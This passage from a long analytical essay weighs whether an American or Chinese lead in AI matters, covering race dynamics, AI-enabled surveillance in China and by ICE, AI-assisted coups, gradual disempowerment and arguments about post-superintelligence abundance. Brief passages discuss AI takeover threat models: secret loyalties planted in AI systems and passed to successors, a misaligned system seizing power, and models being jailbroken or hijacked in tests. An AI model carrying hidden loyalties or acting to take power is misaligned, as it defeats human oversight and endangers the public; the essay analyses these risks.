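In at least one public example from the United States, OpenAI briefly paused its model for long tasks internally after employees noticed a problem. They didn't wait for a political official to feel threatened. But the pause did not bind any other company, whereas Beijing could order every Chinese company to stop at once. If a Chinese company had paused a model in the same way, outsiders might never have heard about it, so the lack of a well-known Chinese example is weak evidence that none exists.

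### A narrow lead

China's position in the race may matter more than its political system. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A Chinese builder would have to overtake the Americans to finish first and would probably then be only slightly ahead, while an American winner might have months to spare. A builder with a close rival has less room for precautions, so a Chinese victory would probably be more dangerous. The same would be true of an American victory if the Americans had come from eight months behind.

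Even when one country leads, competition between its own companies may keep them from being careful. The closest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company, so OpenAI may be afraid to slow down even when every Chinese competitor is far behind. Beijing could remove this pressure by merging its companies' projects, but that would leave fewer independent teams to notice a mistake.

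Being behind may make China less likely to lose control for now. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander describes Beijing's strategy as a "fast follow", in which China would accept models a year or two behind America's for about a decade, copy American advances, and concentrate on putting AI into factories, robots and drones. A country following this plan mostly builds systems whose problems others have already met, so it is unlikely to be the first to lose control. If it later took the lead, it would have less experience with problems nobody had seen before.

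### How much of this is measured

There is more data on company practice than on any other factor. Two sets of grades put the leading American companies ahead, and American models were harder to jailbreak and hijack in CAISI's tests. There is also plenty of data on deception, but it shows no consistent difference between the countries.

The other comparisons rely more on impressions. Nobody has measured how much America's press and legal protections reduce the risk of losing control. Shih uses speeches and his knowledge of Chinese internet companies to infer what the Party would do, while his critics rely on analogies with Chernobyl and Covid-19. Evaluators can estimate the size of the American lead, but the claim that a narrow lead causes recklessness comes mainly from a mathematical model.

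An American builder is therefore probably somewhat less likely to lose control, if it finishes with a comfortable lead. The data don't show whether the difference is closer to 5 percentage points or 20. If it is 5, the safety advantage justifies adding only about 1.5 points of risk to help the American builder finish first.

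## When AI strengthens rulers step by step

If AI stays controllable and improves gradually, its effect on ordinary people depends mostly on what its owners want. That makes gradual misuse the clearest two-button case, at least while homes, jobs and land remain scarce.

But a government doesn't have to build its own AI. It can buy, rent, copy or steal it from a country it considers its enemy.

### How AI makes repression cheaper

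Rulers have always needed a lot of help to keep people obedient. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, for a population of about 16 million, and still couldn't listen to everyone. Suppose a million people in a city each send 50 messages a day and a clerk can read 5,000 a day. The police would need 10,000 clerks to read everything. Software can read it all and pass on the hundred most suspicious messages, so the police can monitor people they previously had no time to watch.

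The ruler's helpers can also refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led the country for 24 years, fled the same day. Soldiers may refuse because they have friends in the crowd, and judges and clerks may refuse because they worry about what will happen to them if the government falls. A ruler whose police and army are mostly obedient machines has much less to fear from such refusals.

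Workers can bring a government down by striking, because it needs their labour and taxes. If AI does most of the work, a strike does the government little harm. As long as good jobs and flats are scarce, the government can also give them to loyal people and withhold them from critics.

Only cheap surveillance is well advanced so far. No government can yet replace its army with robots or do without human workers.

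AI can also help a government's opponents. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that networks of AI-generated accounts could mass-produce convincing, human-sounding arguments and threaten the Communist Party's rule, according to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. But a government can order phone companies and banks to hand over their data, which its opponents can't do.

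### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government predates ChatGPT. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared unrest in Chinese localities with what the local police bought. It used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies awarded 28,023 of those contracts to facial-recognition companies. Under one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

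Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Contracts had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

It's harder to tell whether the AI worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI and may still have the most protests even if it prevents some. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't influence. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether a protest also broke out in a given place. The researchers checked whether weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

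Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't come from well-run places buying more of every new technology.

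The statistical evidence for the one-quarter reduction is fairly weak in the simplest analysis and somewhat stronger after adjustments for local population and income. It also can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because the police had arrested the organisers. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Within two years of its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 10 more software products, an increase of nearly half, and some of these were for ordinary businesses. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression was therefore helping to pay for innovation, so we can't count on it to hold Chinese AI back. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which is a small step towards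 a police force that needs fewer people.

### What Chinese police can do now

Older surveillance systems could find a person in stored video only if the police already had a picture. Newer products from the Chinese company Hikvision let an officer type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips, according to Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, citing a Financial Times analysis. One tender in Sichuan province set aside about $132,000 for 175 cameras with software that detects unusual behaviour. That is roughly $760 per camera, which few governments would find too expensive.

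Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have extended automation to the courts and to censorship. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, found that the Chinese government is urging courts to use AI even to recommend verdicts and sentences. The government is also paying for models that understand Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages. Companies had little commercial reason to build such models themselves.

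Cheap monitoring can also make it practical to pass laws that would otherwise be unenforceable. A Chinese law that took effect in 2026 forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce rules that reach so far into people's homes. This is a prediction, as there is little evidence yet of how the state enforces the law.

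The system still has gaps. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that AI does much of the work, but that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgements. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), written for the think tank RAND, Mei and Jake Rinaldi call AI a "workaround" for a divided bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not managed to unify, and warn that it may create new weaknesses.

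A leak in 2026 exposed one such weakness. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes a police database for tracking foreigners in the city of Zhangjiakou. It had recorded the British newspaper correspondent Sophia Yan 78 times at one intersection and included a chart for identifying her associates. The site seems to have been a demonstration version, but it contained real people's data, and the researcher who found it was surprised at how easily he got in. A foreign spy or a rival faction inside the Party could get in too.

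### The same test for the United States

One can compare the two countries fairly by asking whether each government uses AI against its lawful critics, and what those critics can do about it.

American agents have used facial recognition on such people. In January 2026, Nicole Cleland, who volunteers with a group that observes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was driving behind an agent near Minneapolis when he stopped and walked up to her car. He addressed her by name, although they had never met, and told her he had facial recognition. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* reports her account and says that an agent photographed another woman at a peaceful protest and told her she was now in a "domestic terrorism" database. Local activists say agents told at least seven American citizens that they were being recorded with facial recognition.

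These encounters are part of a much larger programme. According to a lawsuit reported in The Week's *ICE’s facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg*, agents have used the face-scanning app Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. A Palantir tool maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be correct. Laperruque (2026), in *How ICE Will Spy On Protesters*, describes software that finds phones that were at two or more places, which an agent could use to list people who had attended several protests.

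Mistakes can be serious too. The Independent's *ICE ramping up surveillance with face scans and data tracking* reports that agents near Minneapolis boxed in Luis Martinez's car on his way to work and scanned his face, but the app found no match. They let him go only after he showed the American passport he had started carrying for fear of such a stop. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says its technology helps catch gang members and murderers while respecting civil liberties. But a coalition of advocacy groups says ICE officials have treated a match as proof of citizenship status and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. The coalition also says the department had identified 238 uses of AI by 2025 and kept more than 60 off its public list.

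So both governments use AI on lawful critics. Ryan and colleagues distinguish them by intent, arguing that harm in pluralistic countries comes from neglect while China's is deliberate. That distinction doesn't fit Minneapolis very well, because an agent who tells a protester that she is now in a terrorism database is acting deliberately.

The two countries differ more clearly in what people can do about it. Americans can sue, and two senators have asked the department's inspector general to investigate. In Maine, an observer's lawsuit against ICE has produced court records on how ICE's data can reach border officers (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). The Zhangjiakou database became public because a foreign researcher broke the story, and no Chinese legislator will ask about it. This difference will last only if the American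 government obeys the courts when it loses. It is reasonable to prefer that the American government hold the better tools, but that preference depends on judges, journalists and voters keeping their power.

### Repressing with someone else's AI

A government may not need to build the best AI to use AI for repression. Between December 2025 and August 2026, operators whom Anthropic suspects of working in line with the Chinese government used its Claude models to write dossiers. Their targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exile groups and Falun Gong members, according to HRIC (2026). Chinese security agencies could benefit from American progress in this way before any Chinese company matched it. Anthropic was able to shut the operation down because the models ran on its own service, but it could not shut down a stolen copy.

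Companies also sell surveillance AI openly. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese companies sold disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, while American companies did not.

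Those governments were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Mature democracies showed neither pattern. The purchases may have helped rulers gain more control, but rulers who had already decided to crack down may also have bought cameras to do it, so the pattern doesn't prove that Chinese technology caused the decline. The figures also come largely from press releases and news reports, which leave out secret deals.

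Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, has exported its products to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* says the products enabled mass surveillance of mobile networks. A journalist in one of those countries has more to fear from the products her own government bought than from whichever country is ahead in the AI race.

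### What a rival's lead would add

Repression at home depends on the gap in power between a government and its citizens, not the gap between two governments. Police with AI that is a year out of date can still watch almost anyone who carries a phone. If the United States keeps the eight-month lead that CAISI found, Chinese police might get each new tool eight months later. A dissident could use that time to leave the country, but the delay wouldn't free anyone who stays.

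Keeping the tools out of China for longer would matter more. Geedge has also been researching how to use location data, social media and phone records to predict who will criticize the government. American restrictions on advanced chips seem to have hindered its progress, although officials say it has enough chips for its current products. Tibetan Review's *Chinese company developing AI-powered technology to predict potential dissidents* (2026) calls it an open question whether the restrictions will slow more oppressive uses of AI. The restrictions are also separate from the race to build superintelligence. The United States could restrict chips without trying to build it first, and could also finish first and then sell chips to China.

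A Chinese lead would probably do more harm through exports than an American one. If the cheapest and most capable system came from a company that didn't ask how buyers would use it, more governments would be able to afford close surveillance. But an American lead would not end the trade in surveillance technology. Autocracies and weak democracies in Beraja and colleagues' data averaged 8.5 deals each, 2.2 with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. Nearly two-thirds were with companies from other countries.

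A lead in AI matters most for coercion abroad, because military threats depend on relative strength. A year's head start in drones and planning software might not frighten a nuclear power, which can still retaliate, but it could frighten Taiwan or Vietnam. If progress is gradual, the leading country would probably put more pressure on smaller countries but not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

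Technology can give a country an advantage over weaker ones without any military threat. Ryan and colleagues found Chinese fishing boats equipped with AI fish-finding platforms in the waters of Mauritania and Vanuatu, where many local fishers have nothing similar. They link one of these boats to a specific illegal fishing incident. A better American model would not help the local fishers unless somebody gave them access to it or enforced the limits on foreign boats.

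A Chinese official can also reason that an American lead would let Washington threaten China over Taiwan or enforce sanctions more tightly. For a small country, the more dangerous winner may be the power it already has a quarrel with.

### A seizure of power inside a democracy

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate. People who want a democracy to stay ahead in AI usually assume that it will remain a democracy.

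A head of state might replace officers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to keep him in office. Today, enough officers could stop him by refusing. If AI runs most of the drones and vehicles and has to follow his orders, the officers' refusal might not matter.

The plotters could also be inside an AI company. Davidson and his co-authors worry that developers could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might pass on when it helps build its successors. With exclusive access to the most capable systems, a few executives or officials could also plan and hack better than anyone trying to stop them.

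One reply is that a democracy has more ways to prevent this than a one-party state. The three researchers recommend training AI to refuse to take part in coups, inspecting it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems. A legislature can require these measures, and courts can enforce them. In China one party already controls the army and the courts, so its leaders could use AI against their opponents without a coup.

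This reply is partly right, but most of a democracy's obstacles to a power grab are people who can refuse to take part, and AI could replace many of them. Secrecy weakens the remaining obstacles, since a legislature can't demand an inspection of a project it doesn't know about. A plotter who replaces people with AI also loses the people who might have checked that AI, which gives a misaligned system a better chance to take power for itself.

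The risk of a coup need not change which country someone prefers. Suppose an American values an American victory at 1 and a Chinese victory at 0.2, but thinks there is a 20% chance that an American victory would end in a coup at home, which they also value at 0.2. An American victory is then worth 0.84 on average, still far more than a Chinese one.

However, the risk of a coup can make racing pointless. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, but that haste and secrecy also raise the risk of a coup from 20% to 50%. The average outcome is then worth 0.52 either way, even if racing adds no risk of losing control. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but anyone who wants to race for the sake of democracy should care whether racing makes a coup easier.

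### Losing influence under any flag

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anybody seizing it. Governments and companies now serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, the people in charge have less reason to listen to everyone else. They may eventually rely on AI so heavily that they have little influence themselves.

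Every step could seem sensible. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one whose AI makes decisions faster, and a ministry hands its paperwork to AI because citizens want quicker answers. Each system might do exactly what its user asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and the result of many systems rather than one. In the pathway it describes, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

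These pressures exist in both countries. American companies fear losing customers to each other, local officials in China want faster growth, and each government worries about falling behind the other. If these pressures are enough to cause disempowerment, gradual progress could end as a one-button case even though it starts as the clearest two-button case. A race would then speed up the disempowerment, because refusing to hand a task to AI would seem to give the other side an advantage.

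*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is doubtful because people usually notice when they lose their jobs, and while they still have power they could tax AI companies, restrict automation or vote for someone who promises to. People can also have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in democracies court them for their votes.

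Citizens who can vote out a government have a better chance of stopping the process than citizens who can't, so the builder's political system may still matter. But Beijing could slow automation by decree if the Party felt threatened, and American voters could find that companies simply moved the work abroad. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention will need international coordination as well as regulation at home. A country that acted alone to protect its workers would lose business, which gives the two governments a reason to agree on limits, whichever is ahead.

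## Why abundance might make the ruler's identity unimportant

If AI made everything people want extremely cheap, they could live well even if nobody needed them as workers or soldiers. Scott Alexander thinks this would hold even under a ruler they would never have chosen. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he says AI is unlikely to leap to superintelligence and still obey people, but if it did, he would find it hard to care much whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg controlled it.

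His argument has four steps:

1. A controlled superintelligence produces so much that material goods are no longer scarce.
2. Sharing those goods therefore costs the ruler almost nothing.
3. Nobody can overthrow the ruler, so repression no longer serves a purpose.
4. Any ruler who isn't a sadist will therefore let people live well.

He concludes that replacing one of these rulers with another isn't worth lowering humanity's chance of survival. In the formula for racing, this means V_B, the value of the rival's victory, is so close to V_A that it hardly matters who wins.

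The second and third steps can fail separately. Rulers could share the output but go on repressing people, who will then be rich and afraid. They could also stop the repression and keep the output for themselves, which will leave people free to complain but poor.

### How small a share would be enough

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour in electricity. If computers could think as well for as little, most mental work would cost almost nothing, and robots could do the physical work. The 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* also covers how much energy such an economy could use. People now use roughly 10 trillion watts, and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere carries thousands of times as much. An economy that caught most of that light would leave little for plants, so growth on that scale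 would probably require solar collectors in space or much more efficient machines.

World output is now roughly $14,000 per person a year. If output grew 10,000-fold, a ruler could give everyone on Earth ten times that amount, about $140,000 a year, and keep 99.9% of production.

Alexander does a similar calculation in *Open Thread 415*. After 100-fold growth, keeping people as well off as they are today would take 1% of all wealth, and after million-fold growth it would take 0.0001%. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

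These calculations describe the end of the process, which could be decades away. Even if output grew 30% a year, it would take 35 years to grow 10,000-fold. After ten years it would be about fourteen times today's level, and giving everyone ten times today's average would take 73% of it. By then, a ruler might already have an army of robots, and many people might have lost their jobs. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects AI to raise productivity enormously while making labour less important, and puts inequality first among eight challenges for economic policy.

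Sharing also becomes easier because money has diminishing returns, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot. Economists often assume that each doubling of income brings the same benefit, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year helps as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. On that assumption, giving up 0.1% of world output would bother a ruler about as much as losing $50 a year bothers someone who earns $50,000. A tenfold rise for a recipient on today's average income would bring a benefit about 2,300 times as large as the ruler's loss. A ruler who cared about just one of the eight billion recipients even a two-thousandth as much as about himself would therefore want to share.

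But a ruler who didn't care about other people at all would have no reason to give up even 0.1%, so Alexander's condition that the ruler not be a sadist is slightly too weak. Alexander says the ruler also needs enough decency not to ruin the future, and the sense to take good advice from a superintelligence. He thinks Xi, Biden and Zuckerberg would all meet these conditions. An indifferent ruler might do no harm if everyone already had access to the AI and he only had to leave them alone. But if he controlled every factory, people would get only what he chose to give them.

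Some desires may also be much harder to satisfy than hunger. A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that one such desire is enough to keep someone wanting more money. A ruler who wanted to build as many temples as possible would count every planet he gave away as a loss. But giving away 0.1% of the output would reduce the number of temples by only a thousandth, so a little concern for others would still be enough to make him share that much.

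The idea that superintelligence would make it easy to be generous is older than Alexander's essay. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) name resource allocation as one of four areas that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. Whereas Alexander makes a prediction, they recommend that a tiny fraction of future resources go to aims that hardly anyone opposes for any reason other than the resources required, such as a guaranteed income for everyone.

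### Would the ruler share?

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the butcher provides our dinner because selling it benefits him, not because he is kind. *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from this remark and warns that ordinary people could be in danger even if AI stays aligned and becomes a regular part of the economy. *Forging a new AGI social contract* describes a similar exchange of labour for benefits between people and society, which would end if machines did all the work.

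The closest existing examples are countries that live on oil, where a government can get rich without needing most of its people to work. In these countries, it clearly mattered who was in charge when the oil money arrived. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saved the money in a fund that belongs to the public. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head after an oil boom began in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor under Teodoro Obiang, who has been president since 1979. Kuwait gives generous benefits to its citizens but not to the foreign workers who make up most of its population.

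Alexander could reply that even Obiang's oil money was limited. Giving every citizen ten times the average income would have taken far more than everything Obiang had, so his choice doesn't show what he would have done if the same gift had cost him 0.1% of his wealth. Many billionaires already give away a larger share than that, and poverty persists partly because a small share of today's wealth isn't enough to end it.

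But governments sometimes refuse to share even when it is cheap. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, although foreign aid was only about 1% of the federal budget. Some of the agency's opponents wanted to save money, but others thought aid was wasteful or that foreigners weren't America's responsibility. Abundance would remove the first objection but not the others.

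*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* reports that China gave 0.03% of its output to charity, the lowest share among 24 major countries, while the United States gave 1.44%. The essay puts little weight on this difference because the two cultures and economies are so unlike each other, and charity figures also leave out what governments do. The table shows how much the same shares would provide if AI multiplied each country's output.

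| Share given away | After 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (Chinese charity) | 3% of the country's present output | 3 times its present output |
| 1.44% (American charity) | 1.4 times | 144 times |
| 25% (American government redistribution) | 25 times | 2,500 times |

After 100-fold growth, giving at the Chinese rate would provide each person with only 3% of today's average income, while giving at the American rate would provide more than today's average. After 10,000-fold growth, even the Chinese rate would provide three times today's average. So if people keep giving the same share of what they have, national habits of giving could matter a great deal early on and much less later.

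That is a large assumption, because most redistribution today depends on voters. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) points out that the United States has had the world's largest economy for decades, and uses how the country shares its wealth now to judge how it would share future wealth. The essay predicts that AI will help an oligarchy lock in its power. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes research showing that the British workers with the highest incomes also own the most wealth, and so stand to gain most if AI raises returns on capital.

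Alexander is much less worried about oligarchs. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he calls the futures in which they capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited wealth for all. Even in those futures, he thinks one generous oligarch would be enough. He jokes that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, at worst you would own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. This assumes that Amodei is one of the winners and keeps his pledge when nobody can enforce it.

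*On owning galaxies* gives reasons to doubt that today's property rights would survive a sudden leap to superintelligence. Ordinary people could try to secure a share of the wealth before then, while courts can still enforce their claims. For example, Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses funds in which the government owns capital and pays everyone the dividends, as well as limits on people's right to sell their shares. Such a fund would give citizens a legal claim to the wealth, so they wouldn't have to rely on the ruler's generosity, but a ruler who no longer had to obey the courts could cancel the payments.

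### American and Chinese attitudes

In the 2025 discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant expects China to share wealth more fairly than the United States. He argues that for fifty years American productivity gains have gone mainly to the very rich while workers' wages stagnated. He also argues that the Communist Party keeps China's capitalists under control. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity" and boasts of having ended extreme poverty. Chinese authorities have publicised court rulings that protect workers whose jobs AI could take over, while American companies replace such workers with no government reaction.

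Another participant replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", meaning generous benefits that he thinks make people lazy. Xi has also been reluctant to give consumers money during downturns, preferring to invest in strategic industries. This may be partly because he can't afford a Western welfare state, in which case abundance would change his mind. But he also tells young people to "eat bitterness" because hardship builds character. Someone who believes that may not want to make life easy for people even if it costs him nothing. Plenty of American politicians also think people should work for what they get.

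The same participant thinks the United States would be more likely to change course, because elections give people a chance to react when AI takes their jobs. Americans could move to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, just as China moved to markets after Mao while still calling itself socialist. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long supported a basic income. Elections seem to give the United States an advantage as long as whoever controls the AI still has to obey an elected government.

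People outside the US and China can't vote in American elections, and neither government has promised to support them. One American in the discussion says that "America First" is controversial among educated Americans, while people he met in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have. This might suggest that the US would share more with foreigners, but it is one person's impression, and the closure of USAID suggests otherwise. *China won't win the AI race* cites Gallup polling in which more people worldwide disapproved of each country's leadership than approved of it. A Kenyan might reasonably expect to get something from either winner if output grew 10,000-fold, but very little if it grew tenfold.

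*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* agrees that companies and governments would lose their incentive to care about people, but predicts that people wouldn't be poor, because governments could easily pay for a basic income out of the new wealth. It mainly warns that society would stop changing and that whoever had power at the start would keep it for good.

### Would a secure ruler stop repressing?

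Alexander considers whether Xi would put people in camps. He argues that Xi detained Uyghurs because he feared they would revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with a superintelligence. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* adds that if tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted violence, the government would have less reason to police what people say or think. It could ignore protests because they wouldn't threaten its power.

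China's treatment of the Uyghurs gives this some support. The mass detentions began in 2017, after several deadly attacks, including one at Kunming railway station in 2014 that killed 31 people. Fear of separatism was clearly part of the motive. But outside researchers estimate that the camps held around a million people, far more than could have been planning violence. Officials also treated ordinary religious practice as a warning sign. A government that wanted only to prevent attacks would have had little reason to care how people prayed, unless it thought religion led to rebellion.

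*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched. By 1937, for example, Stalin had defeated every serious rival, yet his police executed about 680,000 people over the next two years.

This evidence is limited because no past ruler was as secure as the one Alexander imagines. Stalin knew that a bodyguard could shoot him on any day of his rule. Defenders of the fear explanation can always say that a repressive ruler must still have been afraid of someone, so their explanation is hard to disprove, but history also offers little evidence for it.

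China since Mao fits neither view well. Mao was the unchallenged leader when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, in which crowds of students and workers attacked teachers and officials. Some people think he was pursuing his ideals, since he encouraged attacks on his own bureaucracy when nobody could threaten him. Others point out that he had lost influence over daily government after the famine of 1959 to 1961 and wanted to remove the colleagues who had gained it.

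Deng Xiaoping then allowed people much more freedom, partly because he feared for the Party's survival. The Party had just lost much of its popular support, and he needed economic growth to save it, which required letting people farm and trade for themselves. So fear doesn't always lead to repression, but it contributed to it in 1989. When protesters demanded political change that year, Deng approved sending in the army, which killed at least hundreds of people in Beijing.

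Xi governs a far richer and stronger country than Deng did, but he has tightened control over speech, religion and Hong Kong. If strength alone made rulers relax, China should now be freer than it was in the 1980s. Xi may still feel insecure, since the Soviet Communist Party seemed permanent until shortly before it lost power. A superintelligence could give him the security he lacks, but it could also help him find every critic he has missed.

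Fear doesn't explain all persecution either. The Nazis used trains and guards to murder Jewish children while they were losing a war. Many Nazis believed that Jews threatened Germany, a delusion that no amount of military strength would have cured. Optimists hope that a superintelligence would correct such delusions, and it might if the ruler asked for the truth and listened, but he could instead order it to agree with him.

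Some governments also repress people to change them. China's 2026 law against teaching children ideas that harm ethnic unity targets what families believe, so a government with that goal might keep the law even if no minority could ever rebel. Alexander accounts for how cheap generosity would become, but surveillance and punishment would become cheap too. If generosity and repression both cost almost nothing, the result depends on what the ruler wants.

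Rulers also make concessions out of fear. One theory is that Western countries became democracies because elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent strikes and revolutions. If that is right, a ruler who no longer fears a revolt has less reason to run camps, but also less reason to hold elections or pay pensions. Alexander mentions only the first effect in the third step.

If a secure ruler let people say whatever they liked, that would be a great improvement for someone who would otherwise be in prison. But as *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* points out, speech that can't change anything may add little to people's lives. The essay predicts, without much confidence, that a Chinese government with a superintelligence would allow somewhat more personal freedom than it does today.

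### Before the ruler is secure

Even if a secure ruler would be kind, people would benefit only if they survived the ruler's rise to power. YonatanK (2025), in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, wants researchers to take seriously the possibility that a small group will use obedient AI to kill most other people. For an ordinary person, a controlled AI could then be as deadly as one that nobody controls. This undermines a common defence of building AI, that some risk of losing control is acceptable because everyone will benefit if things go well. People would be less willing to accept that risk if they might also be killed when the AI worked as intended.

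A ruler might do this to prevent anyone else from building a rival system. His monopoly is at risk as long as other countries have scientists and computers, and he could be tempted by a weapon that would remove the threat forever. He wouldn't have to enjoy hurting people, so Alexander's test for sadism wouldn't identify him.

Mitchell Porter, replying to YonatanK, doubts that any great power would go so far, because he thinks leaders can contemplate terrible actions but generally don't want to exterminate humanity. He thinks a winner would more likely take advanced technology away from every other country, which could reduce their people to a peasant's life. They would then lack the abundance Alexander describes, at least until the winner felt safe enough to share. Porter also expects this period to be short, because he thinks a superintelligence would soon do most of the thinking behind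 every decision, even if a human was nominally in charge.

Another commenter, Seth Herd, thinks that a ruler who had killed most people would probably rebuild civilisation to his own vision, and that the new civilisation could eventually contain more joy than suffering. Herd adds that this would still be a catastrophe for him and everyone he knows. The claim that any ruler would let people live well is therefore ambiguous, because the people living well in a hundred years might not be the people alive today or their descendants.

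Who wins could matter a great deal during this period. The United States and China would each have the strongest reason to disarm the other. A citizen of either country who agreed with Alexander about life after the transition could therefore still fear the other country's victory. People in countries that couldn't threaten the winner might be safer from attack, but they couldn't resist if the winner decided to take away their technology too.

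### Does Alexander still believe it?

Alexander's November 2025 essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, appears to contradict his earlier argument. It opens by saying that people who expect more from AI should care more about having "the free world get it first". Under the surplus argument, the ruler's identity should matter a lot while AI is a useful military technology, but much less once AI can satisfy everyone's wants.

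The opening could be a concession to his opponents. In a footnote, Alexander says he accepts the idea of a race for the purposes of the essay and directs readers elsewhere for objections to it. But near the end he speaks for people who worry about AI safety, including himself, and writes that "we actually want to win the race with China". He reasons that anyone who understands what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let dictators have it. That is his own view, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence that Xi would be good enough.

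Alexander's two essays are compatible on the practical question. In 2023 he said that changing the ruler wasn't worth a lower chance of survival, but he could still prefer one ruler when that choice doesn't reduce the chance. In the later essay he argues that there is almost no such tradeoff, because safety laws would shrink America's tenfold advantage in computing power only to about 9.8-fold. He therefore never has to say how much extra danger he would accept to keep superintelligence away from a dictator.

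He hasn't clearly explained how he reconciles the two. The main text of the 2025 essay doesn't mention the surplus argument. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* returns to it a few months later, but discusses rich oligarchs rather than dictators.

Someone who finds the surplus argument fairly convincing may still have reason to care who wins. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the argument is right and the rival's victory is worth 0.95, and a 30% chance that it is wrong and the rival's victory is worth only 0.2. The average is about 0.73. Raising the preferred builder's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 would then justify a relative fall of about 9% in the chance of keeping control, compared with 1.5% for someone certain that the argument is right and 29% for someone certain that it is wrong.

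## What abundance would leave for the ruler to decide

A superintelligence could give everyone a large house and good medical care, and a ruler who cared even slightly about other people might let it. He would still decide who may vote, who may have children and how long criminals stay in prison, because more wealth doesn't settle those questions.

### Political freedom

Even if a secure ruler stopped punishing protesters, people would have no way to keep that freedom if he changed his mind.

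Governments already restrict things that are cheap and plentiful. In 2021 China limited people under 18 to about three hours of online games a week. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* cites Xi's dislike of video games and boy bands as a sign that he cares little whether people enjoy their lives. Children can get around the limit by borrowing a parent's account, but a superintelligence could detect every case.

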